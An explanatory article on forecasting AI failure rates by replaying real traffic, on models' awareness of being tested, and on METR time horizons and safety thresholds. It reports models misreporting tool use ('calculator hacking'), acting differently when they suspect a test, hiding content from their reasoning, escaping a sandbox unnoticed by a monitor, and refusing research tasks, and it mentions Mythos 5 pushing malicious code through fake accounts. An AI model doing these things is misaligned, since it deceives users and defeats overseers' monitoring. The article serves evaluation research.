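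The hardest forecast to beat was a carried-over default, which assumes that each kind of failure will be as common as it was under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than this default for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but no better on average. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. The old rate is a good forecast for failures whose rate has changed little, but before release nobody knows which those are.

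The same judges scored the forecasts and the outcomes, so accuracy here means that the two measurements agreed. If a judge missed half of all cases both times, the forecast could look perfect even though the predicted and measured rates were both half the true rate.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so that the traffic matched and only the replay software could differ from real use. The software caused most of the largest errors. With perfect replay software, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

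An evaluator could check before release whether replays misstate failure rates by replaying the current model on its own traffic. If the replay finds a failure half as often as it occurs in use, doubling the failure rate forecast for the new model is a reasonable correction, provided the software affects both models equally.

The age of the traffic matters too. Failure rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than between models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of that variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

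### What replay can't cover

A replayed conversation can only include tools that existed when it took place. Even those tools are hard to reproduce, because their outputs depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues dealt with this by having a second model simulate the tools' outputs. They tried it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. A third model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the second model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool outputs and read-only network services.

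When a model is given a new tool, evaluators have no past outputs from the tool and no earlier conversations showing what users will ask the model to do with it. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

Rare failures are the other large gap. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has less than a 10% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% requires replaying about 30 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose that all such failures occur in the 0.1% of conversations that involve passwords. The failure rate among those is 1 in 10,000, so replaying 30,000 of them gives the same 95% chance, and dividing the measured rate by 1,000 gives the overall rate.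 This works only if the evaluator knows which kinds of conversation are likely to contain the failures.

The sample also left out business customers, programmers who use OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not apply to them. A company releasing its first model may have no earlier traffic to sample. Outside auditors have the same problem, so Williams and colleagues tested forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private traffic. Old public conversations are still useful for forecasting, at least for ordinary chat with OpenAI's models.

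### How often models suspect a test

Replay also removes most of the clues that a conversation is a test. Williams and colleagues measured this on GPT-5.2 by asking a separate copy of the model whether each finished conversation was real use or an evaluation. They also used monitors to search the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about the oversight process.

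| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls the conversation an evaluation | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning states that it is in an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |

In replayed conversations, each of the three rates was within a factor of 2.6 of its value in real use, so the first rate was at most about 14%. The copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". When it mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

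These figures also show that suspicion of being tested is a poor guide for a model in use. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is a traditional test, about 98% of the conversations that the copy calls evaluations are real. A model that took less care whenever it suspected a test would mostly do so with real users.

AISI measured how often models suspected, unprompted, that they were being tested in a higher-stakes setting. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. It found none, although two of the models often refused to help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

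By December, AISI had recorded a much higher rate. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This result can't be compared directly with the April figures, because the rate depends on the scenario as well as the model.

Anthropic uses a stricter measure that draws on a model's internal activations. It counts a test transcript only if the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the share of transcripts counted as 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

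Measures that rely on written reasoning may miss more of a model's suspicion that it is being tested as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when told to. These details come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A fall in stated suspicion could therefore mean that a model suspects tests less often, or only that it writes the suspicion down less often.

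A monitor's record on older models can also go out of date. The same news report describes an AISI test of a monitor that sees a model's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, earlier models escaped without triggering an alarm in fewer than 15% of their attempts. A pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off did so in 45% of its attempts. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

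### When suspicion does less damage

Suspicion distorts a test only if it is more or less common there than in real use, and only if it changes what the model does. The size of the distortion is the product of the two differences:

failure rate in use − failure rate in tests = (suspicion in tests − suspicion in use) × (failure rate without suspicion − failure rate with suspicion)

Suppose a model fails 2% of the time when it suspects nothing and 0.2% of the time when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 96% of tests and 5% of real conversations, it will fail 0.27% of tests and 1.91% of real conversations, about seven times the test rate. If it is suspicious 30% of the time in both, suspicion still changes its behaviour, but the test failure rate matches the real one at 1.46%.

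A model's suspicion that it is being tested has to fall on the same kinds of task in tests and in real use, as well as arise at the same overall rate. If a model is suspicious of dangerous requests in tests and of homework in real use, the tests show nothing about how it treats a dangerous request that it believes is real. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment. If tests and real use contain the same tasks, the first kind should arise equally often in both.

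They removed most of the second kind. They copied the tools and prompts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used the copy to run ordinary tasks from AISI's own work. When asked to tell one of these runs from a real session shown beside it, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Runs of the sabotage scenarios remained easier to recognise. Few models currently do such high-stakes work, so a model asked to do it has good reason to suspect a test, however realistic the environment.

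Anthropic's figures also leave out part of the formula. According to cheema, the company reports how often Mythos 5.2 is aware of being tested but hardly estimates how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without that second factor, nobody can say whether an awareness rate of 43% matters a great deal or not at all. An evaluator could estimate the effect by running the same scenario with and without the clues that reveal it is a test.

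Newer models behaved better in simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident at AISI. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains this. If the models behaved better because they recognised the test, the improvement may not extend to real use, as it should if training caused it.

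A model that behaves better in pre-release tests than in real use will look safer than it is. One that attacks systems only because it believes they are simulated may look more dangerous than it is, unless it also mistakes real systems for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did.

### The 50% time horizon

Evaluators also carry pass marks and human baselines from one generation of models to the next. METR's time horizon is a well-documented example. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a logistic curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

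In November 2026, METR's researchers reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A stricter success level gives a much shorter time. Suppose the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles:

| Chance of success | Task length |
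|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 99% | 8 minutes |

METR has kept the 50% reliability level since it introduced the measure in March 2025. A middle level is easier to estimate because a few faulty tasks barely affect it. If 2% of tasks were impossible, for example, no model could show 99% reliability, but the 50% estimate would change little. However, 50% is too low a standard for work in which failures have serious consequences.

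The curve may also be the wrong shape for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

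The human baseline for a task is the average time of only the people who succeeded at it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47% but change the doubling time by less than 10%. Multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't affect how fast they grow, so a biased baseline can still measure a trend well. It is much less suitable for checking whether a model has reached a fixed limit. If a safety rule applied at 40 hours, a model measured at 30 hours would fall under the limit, but the correction would put it between 38 and 44 hours.

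### Keeping or revising a test

The main argument for keeping a test unchanged is that results remain comparable. METR's revision of its task set shows how much this matters. Most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR needed longer ones for stronger models. With the revised set, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports. This raised the implied growth per year from about 10-fold to 17-fold, and the increase came from the revision, not from new progress by the models. METR acknowledged that the new tasks probably measure a slightly different quantity but considered the improvement worth it. It published the doubling time under both versions, so readers can see the effect of the change.

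The argument for revising a test is that it stops distinguishing between models once they can do nearly all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 reached this point in early 2026. Its estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The top of that range is 12.5 times the bottom, or about a year of progress at METR's doubling times. A safety limit of 40 hours would have been useless for this model, because the test couldn't show whether the model was above or below it.

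Statistical choices carried over from earlier models can distort the results for newer ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, a penalty on the fitted curve that works much like a prior. Correcting it lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Recent models were probably affected more because few of the tasks were hard enough to be informative about them, and a prior has more influence when there is less evidence.

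Noisy results also make it easy to revise too much. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. In March, largely because of Opus 4.6, Cotra decided that this was much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original prediction, although it comes from different tasks.

Replacing a test is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an online essay, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Some abilities are also hard to score regardless of budget. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's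 staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks applies to work of this kind.

### Danger thresholds without a number

Developers' safety frameworks set danger thresholds, levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. Keeping these thresholds stable is also meant to stop a company from quietly loosening one as its models approach it, but this works only if outsiders can tell where the threshold is.

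Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its second threshold for biological risk. In one exercise, expert teams used the model on a demanding research task, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. None of the teams' reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but objects that it is unclear what higher number would have changed it.

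Without a limit set in advance, evaluators would naturally compare each model with the previous one, and a series of modest increases may never look like a crossing. Four more increases of the same proportion would take the estimate from 15 days to about 150. The third would cross a limit of, say, 60 days.

Mowshowitz also disagrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 did not cross an autonomy threshold. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

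Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The interval is also so wide that a limit of twice the earlier speed would not have settled the question. But with a fixed numerical limit, the disagreement would at least be about the measurement, and anyone could see if Anthropic later changed the limit.
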